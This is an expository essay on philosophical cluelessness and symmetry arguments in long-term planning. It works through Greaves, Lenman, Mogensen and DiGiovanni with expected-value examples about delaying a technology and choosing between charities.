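# Unknown Paths to Catastrophe and Flourishing: Symmetry Arguments in Long-Term Planning

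## Acting without knowing which choices lead to ruin or success

Long-term planning means making choices now with regard for people who will live after the planners are dead. Governments do it when they decide where to bury nuclear waste or how fast to cut emissions. Philosophers have raised a general doubt about it. A large decision has unforeseen effects that may continue for centuries and together matter far more than anything the planners had in mind. Some of these effects might help ruin humanity, and others might help it flourish. If the planners cannot tell which, it is not obvious that they have any reason to prefer one plan to another.

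One response is the symmetry argument that unknown effects are as likely to favour one option as the other, and so give no reason to prefer either. Some conclude from this that planners should rely on the effects they can foresee, others that they have no basis for long-term plans. The dispute is more than a century old and belongs to both ethics and decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally under uncertainty.

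### Moore's demand and Lenman's charge

The philosopher G. E. Moore described this difficulty in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He observed that choosing one act over another may change the universe for all later time, but we know too little about causes to predict effects far ahead. In his view, no one would rationally guide a choice by a forecast of more than a few centuries, and people are usually content to have secured a balance of good over some years or days. To justify this, they need a reason to believe that later effects will not generally "reverse the balance of good" secured in the period they can foresee. Moore held that without such a reason, nobody can call an act even probably right.

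Moore tentatively argued that the effects of an act seem to thin out over time into trifling changes spread over a wide area, whereas the things that matter greatly are mostly prominent and local. So in most cases, our choice will make no important difference a hundred years from now. He conceded that this still needed proof, but in the next section of the chapter he assumed that an act with better foreseeable effects is also generally better in total.

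Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives an example that makes it hard to believe that an act's effects thin out over time. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across a road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, and they delay some people and hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then an effect of the decision to help. The difference between what one child does in a lifetime and what another would have done easily exceeds the value of one safe crossing, and the number of changed identities grows with each generation. Greaves concludes that, for any two acts, no one can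 justifiably be much more than 50% confident that a particular one will actually have the better consequences.

James Lenman had already used facts of this kind to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. His article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) contains a story that Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. About a hundred years before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie. On a whim he lets her live. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy led to the deaths of the millions Hitler killed. Shiller points out that such cases are common. Hitler's family tree has something like 2<sup>100</sup> places in Angie's generation, vastly more than there were people to fill them,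 and most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler.

*Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a handout for an MIT ethics course, sets out the cluelessness argument against consequentialism step by step. The foreseeable consequences of most morally important acts are a tiny fraction of their actual consequences. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. If consequentialists are correct, hardly anyone can tell whether they are acting rightly, and nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But everybody can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

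Giving up consequentialism would not help a long-term planner much. As Greaves notes, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and they are the main reason for long-term planning.

One reply to Lenman, in the MIT handout, is that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so the reasons we know about keep their strength even if we suspect there are larger ones we don't know about. Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, however any single act turns out. Shiller disputes the premise about ramifying effects. If the world contains a great deal of real chance, the generations between Richard and Hitler act like a shuffle of a pack of cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle does not change the chance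 of drawing any particular card afterwards. If Richard had killed Angie, Hitler would not have existed, but someone much like him might have been about as likely to appear.

That is a good reply for bandits and road crossings, if the world is chancy enough. It is less useful to someone deciding about a catastrophe that might end human history, since extinction would leave no later generations to do the shuffling.

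### From actual outcomes to expected value

Lenman's charge is about what actually happens. Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that consequentialists who judge acts by outcomes face a worse problem than ignorance. Suppose you help the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. What would have happened if you had gone depends on coin tosses and conceptions that never took place, and on the exact millisecond you would have walked in. Hájek argues that there is no truth about most of this for anyone to know.

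He adds the case of a psychopath who considers building a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is not true that billions would die if he built it, because the coin might land tails, but building it is still obviously wrong. The act is wrong because of the chance that billions would die, so a better standard has to account for the chance of an outcome and not only for what would happen.

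The usual remedy is to compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The planner uses the probabilities they can reasonably hold at the time of choosing. An act can then be the better choice even if it turns out badly. This weakens Moore's demand, because the planner no longer has to show that remote effects will not in fact make another option better, only that including them would not change which option has the higher expected value.

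### An invented example: delaying a technology

In an invented case with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a government can delay a powerful new technology or let it go ahead. The technology might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential for a good future, but only after everyone now alive has died. A flourishing future is worth 10,000 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, but it makes people now alive worse off by 1 because they wait longer for the benefits.

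- Go ahead: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- Delay: 0.91 × 10,000 − 1 = 9,099

The lower risk is worth 100 and the cost of delay is 1, so the foreseeable advantage of delay is 99. The catastrophe would come too late for anyone now alive to gain from the lower risk, so the case for delay depends entirely on long-term benefits. A government that cared only about its present citizens would count the cost of 1 and no benefit.

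The catastrophe is unlikely under both options. On the simplest reading, delay never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have occurred, so it changes the outcome in one case out of a hundred. In the other ninety-nine, the government bears the drawbacks of delay without any benefit. In everyday speech, an effect is foreseeable if we can predict it with some confidence, and nobody can predict in this way that delay will prevent the catastrophe. Greaves points out, however, that comparisons of expected value need a wider sense of the word, in which an effect is foreseeable if the evidence gives clear overall reason to think it more likely under one option than under another, even if it is improbable under both. Avoiding the catastrophe is a foreseeable effect of delay in this sense. The difference between 10% and 9% is a foreseeable asymmetry, meaning a difference between the options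 in their foreseeable effects.

A possible effect is unforeseeable if the evidence does not clearly tie it to one option rather than the other. An effect can be unforeseeable even if it is only hours away, like the child whom someone conceives on the evening of the road crossing, while a lower risk of extinction in two centuries may be foreseeable. An effect can also be unforeseeable even if someone has thought of it. The government can imagine that a rival state will use the delay to press ahead with less care, or that the rival will take the chance to slow down too. If the evidence clearly favoured one of these stories, the effect would be foreseeable and would change the 99. If there are reasons on both sides and no clear verdict, it remains unforeseeable. The many altered conceptions that any national policy brings about are also unforeseeable, as are possibilities that have occurred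 to no one.

Real efforts to prevent catastrophe have side effects like these, and Friederich (2025) gives several examples in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*. A country that cuts its nuclear arsenal may become less able to retaliate, which makes a first strike against it more attractive. Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics may cause an outbreak from their own laboratory. Research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight may weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions, which could cause more warming overall. Friederich thinks that such side effects are the rule and that exceptions are surprisingly hard to find. His examples show that a planner who has worked out the intended effect may have left out others of comparable size, though they do not show that the efforts do harm on balance.

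The comparison therefore has two terms, both in units of expected value:

total difference = foreseeable difference + unforeseeable difference

For the invented case, this gives 99 plus an unknown, so delay is the better option as long as the unknown is above −99. If delay raised the risk of catastrophe by just one percentage point in some overlooked way, that would be worth −100 and would reverse the result.

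Most of the disagreement is about the second term. Greaves takes it to be zero in cases like the road crossing, where any story in which helping leads to disaster is matched by an equally plausible one in which not helping does. If the term is also zero for the government, it should delay, and the margin is exactly 99. Others deny that the term has any definite value. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that planners who cannot conceive of many of the relevant futures cannot rank the total effects of one strategy above those of another. In that case, the sum of 99 and the second term may well be indeterminate too.

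People who give priority to preventing irreversible catastrophe can admit that the term might be negative but expect the foreseeable gain to outweigh it. A more patient planner will say that the government can reduce the term's size by learning more, and can keep its choice reversible in the meantime. A planner can also set the term aside and decide on the 99 alone, without claiming anything about what the unknown effects add up to. In this example, that leads to the same decision as claiming that they cancel. But a planner who claims that they cancel must defend a judgment of probability, while one who sets them aside must defend a decision rule by explaining why it is reasonable to ignore effects that may be enormous.

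### Two uses of the symmetry argument

Suppose the government's advisers agree that the unknown effects of delay are as likely to be good as bad. One adviser reasons that these effects cancel out, so the government should decide based on the effects it can foresee. By this reasoning, the second term is zero and the first is 99, so the government should delay.

Another adviser takes the symmetry argument further and reaches the opposite decision. She says nobody knows which policies lead to a flourishing future and which lead to ruin. To her, the supposed reduction from 10% to 9% is just one more story about the far future, matched by an opposite story, so long-term planning gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. The 100 therefore drops out of the calculation, leaving only the loss to people now alive. The total is −1, so the government should not delay.

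The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version of the second view in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that we cannot justifiably guess which of our available actions are more likely to have good effects a billion or more years from now. He thinks we are not even justified in believing that nuclear war or human extinction is more likely to be bad than good over such a span. In the invented case, this casts doubt on the values of 10,000 and 0 as well as the probabilities. But his claim is about the very distant future, so a government that hopes to protect the next few centuries could accept it and still delay.

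Ignorance about the other effects of delay is not enough to establish the second adviser's conclusion. If those effects balance, the known difference in risk remains. To remove that difference, she has to show that the evidence about the catastrophe is also balanced, so that the planner has no more reason to think delay lowers the risk than to think it raises it. She can't do this by pointing out that nobody knows whether delay will succeed, because probabilities of 10% and 9% already express that uncertainty. The first adviser needs evidence that delay really does lower the risk, and a reason to treat everything else as balanced. That reason has to rely on some form of the principle of indifference, the rule that propositions should get equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, while Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the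 Principle of Indifference* (2004), replies that practical reasoning cannot do without it.

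## The view that unknown good and bad effects cancel out

The claim that unknown effects cancel out can mean two things. Cancellation in fact means that the actual good and bad effects of a choice will add up to almost nothing, which is a prediction about how history will go. Cancellation in expectation means that, on the planner's evidence, unknown benefits and harms have the same chance of following from either option, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. This can hold even if the actual effects turn out to be huge and nearly all bad.

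Greaves thinks that the option with better foreseeable effects will turn out worse than the alternative about half the time because of unforeseeable effects. But she also thinks that a large class of unforeseeable effects never changes which option has the higher expected value. The first adviser in the delay example needs only the claim about expected value, but older defences of relying on foreseeable effects were about what actually happens.

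### Effects that fade with time

Moore suggested that an act's effects diminish over time because later events depend more on other circumstances, which are the same whichever act we choose. J. J. C. Smart was less tentative in 1973. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he compared remote consequences to "the furthermost ripples on a pond" and held that we do not normally need to consider them.

This protects a judgment based on foreseeable effects only if the later effects shrink quickly. Suppose an act does 1 unit of good now, and its effects on each generation are a third the size of its effects on the one before. The later effects then add up to at most half a unit (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on). Even if all of them were bad, the act would still do more good than harm.

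The effects don't shrink like this in Greaves's road-crossing example, where each generation contains more altered lives than the last. She adds that she could make the same point without mentioning who gets born. In Shiller's card-shuffling example, shuffling gradually reduces an act's influence on the *chances* of later events, but the cards can still end up in a very different order because of the act. The example therefore doesn't support the ripples claim, although it may seem to.

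Long-term planners would have little use for the ripples claim even if it were true. If no choice makes an important difference after a hundred years, then the government in the delay example cannot do much about a catastrophe that would come after everyone now alive has died. The loss of 1 would then remain without the gain of 100.

### Actual effects that balance

Someone who accepts that effects last can still hope that they are numerous enough for the good and the bad to nearly balance. Greaves calls this the cancellation postulate. She reports that Dale Dorsey (2012) found it plausible but admitted there was no evidence for it, and that Tyler Cowen (2006) thought it adequately answered worries about cluelessness, at least for large actions. She thinks it is false, based on the theory of random walks.

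In the simplest random walk, a walker starts at zero and tosses a fair coin before each step, moving one unit forward for heads and one unit back for tails. Suppose each step represents one unforeseen effect of an act, either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1. The average finishing point over many walks is zero, but a single walk usually ends some way ahead of zero or behind it. The typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps.

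Each step adds 1 to the average squared distance from zero, because the next step from position *x* leads to *x* + 1 or *x* − 1 with equal probability, and the squares of these average *x*² + 1. After 10,000 steps, the average squared distance is 10,000, whose square root is 100. The average distance is somewhat lower, about 80.

| Independent effects of size 1 | Typical net effect | Net effect as a share of the total |
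|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.08% |

So the hope that effects balance is partly right. With 10,000 effects, more than 99% of the good and bad typically cancels, and the remaining share shrinks as the number of effects grows. But the foreseeable benefit of helping someone across a road does not grow with the number of effects. If that benefit is 1, it is small compared with a net effect of about 80.

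The chance that 10,000 such effects add up to zero is about 0.8%. Otherwise the total is at least 2 in either direction, because an even number of effects of size 1 always has an even total. The act with the foreseeable benefit of 1 is therefore better about 50.4% of the time and worse about 49.6% of the time. Greaves's limit of about 50% confidence reflects odds like these.

Real effects vary in size and depend on one another, but this does not make the postulate more plausible. If the 10,000 effects came in linked groups of 100, with each group all good or all bad, the typical net effect would rise to about 800. The effects would balance more closely than in a random walk only if good effects tended to lead to bad ones, and it is hard to see why they would. Greaves thinks the postulate is implausible even if only one conception is altered, because the effects of the two possible lives would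 have to differ in value by less than the value of one safe crossing.

Cowen's restriction to large actions helps. Ten thousand effects of size 1 would outweigh a foreseeable benefit of 300 only about once in 750 times. But the judgment then survives because the benefit is large, even though the other effects have not cancelled. Large actions also tend to have more unforeseen effects. If a national policy had ten million of them, their net effect would typically be about 2,500.

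### Greaves's derivation

Random walks count against cancellation in fact, but they also show how cancellation in expectation could hold. Each step is as likely to add 1 as to subtract 1, so its expected value is zero, and the expected total after 10,000 steps is also zero.

Suppose two sealed envelopes contain unknown sums of money, and you have no reason to think that either holds more. Someone has taped a one-pound coin to the left one. If the sums inside are large, the left envelope will be worth more only slightly over half the time, but it is still the better choice. Learning that the envelopes may hold thousands of pounds gives you no reason to prefer the right one.

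Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts are like the contents of the envelopes. Take two acts, A1 and A2, and two ways in which some distant matter might turn out, E1 and E2. Let A1 be helping the old lady and A2 walking on. E1 is a future with an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, and E2 is a future without one. If the choice makes any difference to this, it does so in one of two ways:

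- A1 leads to E1 and A2 leads to E2, so helping brings about the dictator.
- A1 leads to E2 and A2 leads to E1, so walking on brings about the dictator.

Let *p* be the probability of the first pairing and *q* the probability of the second, and write V(E1) and V(E2) for the values of the two futures. Under the first pairing, choosing A1 over A2 changes the value of the outcome by V(E1) − V(E2). Under the second pairing, it changes the value by the same amount in the opposite direction. The contribution to the difference in expected value between A1 and A2 is therefore

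*p* × [V(E1) − V(E2)] + *q* × [V(E2) − V(E1)] = (*p* − *q*) × [V(E1) − V(E2)]

Greaves says there is no particular reason to expect one pairing rather than the other, so any reasonable person will give them equal probability. Then *p* − *q* is zero, so the whole contribution is zero however terrible the dictator would be. Suppose the dictator would do 1,000,000 units of harm and each pairing has a probability of one in a thousand. Helping then has an expected harm of 1,000 units from the first pairing and an expected benefit of 1,000 units from the second.

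The same reasoning applies to every other unforeseeable effect of this kind. Each contributes zero, so the foreseeable effects alone determine which act has the higher expected value.

To use this result, a planner needs to know only that *p* and *q* are equal, not how large they are. The effects don't have to be independent, as they were in the random walk, because expected values add up in the same way whether or not one effect makes another more likely. Fred Feldman (2006) objected that we are even more clueless about expected value than about actual outcomes, since we would have to estimate the expected value of each act before we could compare them. Greaves replies that we need only the difference between the two expected values, and that anything equally likely under both acts cancels out when we calculate it.

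*The Cluelessness Objection*, part of an online guide to utilitarianism, applies this view to saving a child's life. The act has an expected value of one life saved, and our ignorance of its long-term effects doesn't change that figure.

### How MacAskill and Soares apply the view

The philosopher William MacAskill endorsed this reasoning in an interview that DiGiovanni quotes in a 2026 summary of the debate. MacAskill was discussing how our actions change who gets born over the coming thousands of years. He accepted that any action has a large chance of doing harm through such "butterfly effects", but said that the chance of doing even more good than expected cancels this out, so we can go back to "the things you actually can estimate".

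In the quoted remark, MacAskill makes this claim only about the effects of changing who gets born. DiGiovanni lists it among the replies to a broader worry about every consequence that nobody has thought of. Someone could accept MacAskill's claim and still think that a rival state's response to a policy needs separate treatment.

Another of MacAskill's arguments shows that the view also depends on how a planner weighs harms against benefits. *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) summarises his claim that a single drive leads, in expectation, to as many deaths as it prevents. For a consequentialist these cancel, leaving the small foreseeable benefit of the trip. But many people believe that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. If a harm counts double, an unforeseen effect that is equally likely to be a gain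 or a loss of 1 has an expected weight of (½ × 1) − (½ × 2) = −½. Ten thousand such effects have an expected weight of −5,000, which far outweighs a foreseeable benefit of 1. It seems to follow that people who hold this belief should do as little as possible. MacAskill presents this conclusion as a problem for their moral view.

Nate Soares, who writes about AI safety, discusses "black swans", high-impact events that people failed to predict. His example is the probability that Alzheimer's disease will have a cure in seventy years, which he sets at 50% for simplicity. He raises the probability if he expects most black swans to help the search for a cure, and lowers it if he expects most to hinder it. In the passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Soares has no reason to expect either, so he leaves the probability at 50%, though he expects that he may have to revise it a great deal later.

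Soares is discussing the probability of a single event, whereas the government in the delay example has to compare two probabilities, 10% and 9%. Black swans matter to its choice only if they change the gap between them. Suppose the government had left black swans out of its figures and now thinks there is a 50% chance that one will make its policy irrelevant, so that the risk will be the same with or without delay. The expected gap shrinks to half a percentage point, which is worth 50, and delay is still better by 49. The government would have to be more than 99% sure that its policy will be irrelevant before the loss of 1 from delay outweighed the gain. This kind of ignorance reduces the advantage of delay but does not reverse it.

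### Why the view supports long-term planning

If the unforeseeable effects of delay cancel in expectation, the government's comparison depends only on the foreseeable advantage of 99. Delay will almost certainly change who is born, and those people may do good or harm worth far more than 99. A defender of the view can accept this, because the people born if the government goes ahead have the same chances of doing that much good or harm.

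The formula from Greaves's derivation also gives the value of the foreseeable effect. Let A1 be delay, A2 going ahead, E1 a flourishing future and E2 a catastrophe. On the simplest reading of the example, there is a 1% chance that delay leads to flourishing where going ahead would have led to catastrophe, and no chance of the reverse. The contribution is (0.01 − 0) × 10,000, which is 100. If delay could also lead to catastrophe where going ahead would have led to flourishing, the two probabilities might be 3% and 2%, and the contribution would still be 100. The government therefore does not have to show that delay can never cause a catastrophe.

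Very small differences in the chance of catastrophe can decide the choice once everything else contributes zero. If delay loses 1 unit of value, it is still the better option when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. If delay lost nothing, any reduction would be enough. On this view, symmetry supports long-term planning because it removes the unknown effects that might have outweighed a small foreseeable change in the chance of catastrophe. The second adviser reached the opposite conclusion by treating *p* and *q* as equal for the catastrophe too.

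Defenders of the expected-value reply do not always take it this far. An online essay with the same title as Lenman's article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, defends the reply for ordinary acts such as saving a child's life, but sets aside work to avert existential risk as a separate case. The worry is easier to answer for ordinary acts, where most of the unknown effects come from small changes in who gets born. A government that delays a technology also affects laws, industries and the plans of other states, so the reply requires *p* and *q* to be equal for the unknown effects of all these changes too.

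The probabilities *p* and *q* also have to be exactly equal, or close enough that the difference is negligible even when multiplied by the stakes. If the harm from the dictator is 1,000,000, a gap of one in a million between *p* and *q* is worth 1, as much as the road crossing. Greaves thinks equality is obvious when every story has a precise counterpart. For example, moving her hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh that makes many people homeless, leading to an uprising and then democratic reforms, but so might keeping her hand still. She calls this simple cluelessness, where we don't know an option's effects and have no particular reason to expect them to favour either side, and she claims the result only for such cases. The derivation assumes that the two pairings are equally probable, so the government can rely on the 99 only if this is true of the unknown effects of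 delay.

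## The view that unknown effects leave the comparison open

Greaves contrasts simple cluelessness with a harder predicament, which she calls complex cluelessness. A choice between two acts, A1 and A2, is of this kind when three conditions hold:

- Some reasons suggest that A1's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than A2's.
- Other reasons suggest the reverse.
- It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

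In the notation of her derivation, the planner then has no good basis for setting *p* − *q* to zero or any other number. Some philosophers think most long-term planning is like this. They conclude that the comparison of total effects stays open: neither option is better, and the two are not equally good.

### Population and malaria nets

Greaves takes her main example from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the time and money its members give. When she wrote, charity evaluators consistently gave top rankings to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticidal bed nets. The standard estimate of its value counted only the malaria deaths the nets prevent among children under five.

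Each child saved also adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and that person may go on to have children. But parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. Even if the population ends up larger, as Greaves supposes for the sake of argument, it is hard to say whether that is good. She thinks nobody can rule out, or be confident, that overpopulation is serious enough for the knock-on harm to exceed the benefit to the children. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that governments in poor countries may provide less health care if outsiders pay for it.

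This differs from having no reasons at all. In the hurricane example, Greaves can turn any story about moving her hand into an equally plausible one about keeping it still, but she cannot do this with the arguments about population. The claim that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the claim that it has too few, and one body of evidence may well be stronger. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal probability whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

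In the example of the two sealed envelopes, the pound coin taped to the left one was reason enough to choose it. Now suppose a former employee of the firm that filled them tells you that the larger sum usually goes on the right, but a crease in the left one suggests a thick wad of notes. You don't know how far to trust the employee or what else might have caused the crease. It is no longer obvious that you should choose the left envelope for the extra pound.

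Greaves is cautious about how much follows from her three conditions. They also hold when a government decides whether to go to war or raise taxes to pay for schools, and when someone chooses a degree or decides whether to have children. Most people don't feel that they lack a basis for such decisions. She suggests that donors who feel paralysed may be overreacting, or that the three conditions do not explain what troubles them. So someone who thinks the comparison is open needs to do more than point to arguments on both sides.

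### Probabilities that are not single numbers

One way to develop this view is to drop the assumption that a planner must have a single probability for every relevant possibility. Orthodox decision theorists hold that a rational planner settles on one by whatever means, so each option has one expected value and the comparison is never open. Greaves allows that this may be right but explores an alternative in which the planner has an imprecise probability, a set of probability assignments that the planner uses when the evidence does not single out one of them.

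*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives a simple case that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is exactly 1/3. The number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, so the probability of drawing one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A planner who uses imprecise probabilities keeps that whole range.

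Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, defend this approach for decisions about the far future. They argue that any exact probability would be arbitrary, and that such poor evidence is compatible with a wide range of assignments. Both points apply more strongly here than to the urn, where we at least know the possible contents. Kollin and colleagues also object to weighting the assignments and averaging them into a single number. In their view, it borders on incoherence to demand exact weights after admitting that exact probabilities would be arbitrary.

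Each option now has a range of expected values, one for each assignment. Mogensen compares options by the maximality rule, under which a planner should prefer one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. An option is permissible unless some alternative beats it in this way. Other rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities sometimes give different results, and Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out the maximality rule.

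The rule can rank two options even if their ranges of expected value overlap. A ticket that pays £90 for a black ball has an expected value between £0 and £60. The same ticket with a pound coin attached is worth between £1 and £61. The second is better by £1 whatever the urn contains, so the planner should prefer it. The rule doesn't rank two options when one is better on some probability assignments and worse on others.

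### Mogensen's choice between nets and wishes

Mogensen applies the rule to a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for critically ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that nets save the life of a child under five for about $4,500, so nets seem far better.

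He then reviews the evidence on what else the nets might do. Some researchers find that when fewer children die, births fall enough that the population does not grow. Others find a smaller drop, which would leave the population larger. A larger population may put more strain on the natural world, but it may also produce more inventions. If extra lives are good in themselves, a larger population also counts in favour of nets.

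These changes could also affect the risk of human extinction. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering this risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If that is even roughly right, a tiny effect on extinction risk outweighs all the donation's other effects, and nobody knows whether nets make extinction more or less likely.

Kollin and colleagues model the choice with three beneficiaries: a child whom nets would save, a child who would get a wish, and future people taken together. The only uncertainty is whether humanity will deplete its resources. The table gives the value of each outcome.

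| Option | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for wishes, the probability of depletion is 0.3. If the donor pays for nets, the probability is imprecise, because the effects on population might make depletion more or less likely. Kollin and colleagues give a range from 0.3 to 0.8. With that range, nets are never better for future people, which conflicts with their statement that this comparison is open. The calculation below uses a range from 0.2 to 0.8 instead.

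For wishes, the expected value for future people is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 5. Adding 1 for the wish gives a total of 6. For nets, the total depends on the probability of depletion:

| Probability of depletion with nets | Expected value for future people | Total for nets | Total for wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.36 | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | −25 | −15 | 6 |
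| 0.8 | −70 | −60 | 6 |

Nets are better if the probability is below 0.36 and worse if it is above. The set includes assignments both below and above 0.36, so neither option is better overall and the donor may choose either. Yet nets are clearly better for the two children taken together, by 10 to 1. The comparison is open only because of future people, for whom nets are worth anything from −70 to 20 and wishes are worth 5.

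The options are not equally good, because any small improvement to one of two equally good options would make it better. Here neither option would be better on every assignment even if the value of the wish doubled from 1 to 2, which would raise the total for wishes to 7. Nets would be better on every assignment only if saving the child were worth more than 76 instead of 10.

The model shows what follows from a wide range of probabilities, but it gives no reason to think the range is that wide, and Mogensen says he cannot prove that it is. Philosophers have no accepted theory of which probability assignments the evidence allows. One proposal is that the set should include every chance the evidence leaves open, but Mogensen cites a counterexample by James Joyce. You draw a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards one side, another with the same bias towards the other side.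 You know nothing about the bias of your coin, but the probability of each side is exactly one half. So even wide ignorance can leave a precise probability if it is symmetric in the right way. Mogensen relies on the intuition that the evidence about nets is not symmetric in this way, and he thinks the burden of proof is on those who disagree.

He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, and says only that he does not know how to defend them with a plausible decision theory that gives serious weight to the far future. He also does not expect long-term projects to do better. People who try to reduce the risk of extinction are at least aiming at what matters most in his calculation, but he sees no good evidence that their efforts succeed, and the results come too slowly for anyone to check.

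### DiGiovanni's unawareness argument

Mogensen's donor can at least name the relevant possibilities, such as depletion and extinction. DiGiovanni thinks a planner's ignorance goes deeper, and he uses it to argue for a conclusion about all actions. He starts from unawareness, which means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only in outline. The government in the delay example can list "a rival state takes the lead" as a possible result of delay. But that description covers a huge number of futures, some good and some terrible, and the government has no exact way to average their values.

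A planner can add a catch-all to the list of hypotheses, a single hypothesis that stands for every possibility the planner has not thought of. This makes the list complete, but the planner still needs to know how probable the catch-all is and how good or bad the possibilities it covers would be under each option. DiGiovanni argues that we can infer very little about this from the possibilities we know about. They may not even be a fair sample, since people are more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting.

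In June 2026, DiGiovanni set out the argument in three premises about impartial altruism, which he takes to cover an action's consequences for everyone, anywhere in the universe and at any time.

The normative premise is that we are justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if we in some sense expect that a version of ourselves who could add up all the possible consequences would assign the first a higher expected value. It is not enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb, unless we have a reason to believe that the rule tracks total consequences.

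According to the conceptual premise, our understanding of two actions can be so coarse that we have no argument for expecting this idealised self to rank one above the other, or to rank them equally. Their values are then incomparable. DiGiovanni denies that we should avoid this by assigning exact expected values or by always following a best guess. Some critics reply that a guess is worth following if it is even slightly better than chance. He answers that our intuitions about total consequences may track things besides the truth, and that it is unclear how to weigh this against the evidence in their favour.

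The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two actions really is this coarse. DiGiovanni exempts ordinary decisions with ordinary goals, where people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. He thinks they have neither when the goal is the good of everyone for all time. People who pursue that goal keep discovering considerations that turn an apparent benefit into a harm. This gives him an answer to Greaves's point about everyday choices. Someone choosing a degree for the sake of a good career can often make a justified choice, because the goal is limited. If they tried to choose the degree with the best total consequences for the universe, they would be clueless.

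From these premises DiGiovanni concludes that we are not justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

In August, *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) brought together essays challenging the argument. It ran on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. On 1 September, DiGiovanni clarified that the normative premise does not require planners to know what their idealised selves would decide, since a rough expectation is enough. If a planner had exactly as much reason to expect a value of +*x* as −*x*, for every *x*, the expected value would be zero.

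He also accepts that there are impartial reasons to prefer some actions, but he thinks that on balance these reasons favour neither side. A judgment is arbitrary if the planner has no more justification for it overall than for a different verdict. The lack of a formal model to support it does not by itself make it arbitrary.

DiGiovanni thinks we have ambiguous information about possibilities we have not conceived of in detail, and that these possibilities contain weighty reasons on both sides. He does not base his case on the bare possibility that something unknown might count against an action, or on consequences about which we have no information. His argument therefore depends on showing that unawareness is a form of complex cluelessness. A planner with no information about the catch-all could say that its contents are as likely to favour one option as the other, and treat its contribution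 as zero. DiGiovanni also objects to this reasoning on the ground that new discoveries break the symmetry.

One of the strongest objections to the normative premise, which DiGiovanni attributes to Chappell and Mogensen, is that some actions are obviously better for the world than others. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of actions, including rescuing a child and torturing one. Many people are more certain that the rescue is impartially better than they are of any abstract premise about idealised selves. If the premises together imply that this preference is unjustified, these people can reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false.

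DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has the better total consequences. An action is better in this sense only if its possible consequences are better on balance, so a belief that it is better can be no more secure than our beliefs about those consequences. They are too numerous, and interact in ways too complex, for us to trust an intuition about the total. The certainty that torture is wrong may have another source, such as a rule against cruelty, which DiGiovanni does not dispute.

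This is a good reply if the intuition is about total consequences. It will not satisfy someone who thinks that a child's suffering gives us an impartial reason to act even if we cannot judge everything that follows. Proposals to set aside the effects we cannot judge rest on this thought. But either way, the objection gives long-term planners little help, because hardly anyone finds it as obvious that a government should delay a technology as that it should not torture children.

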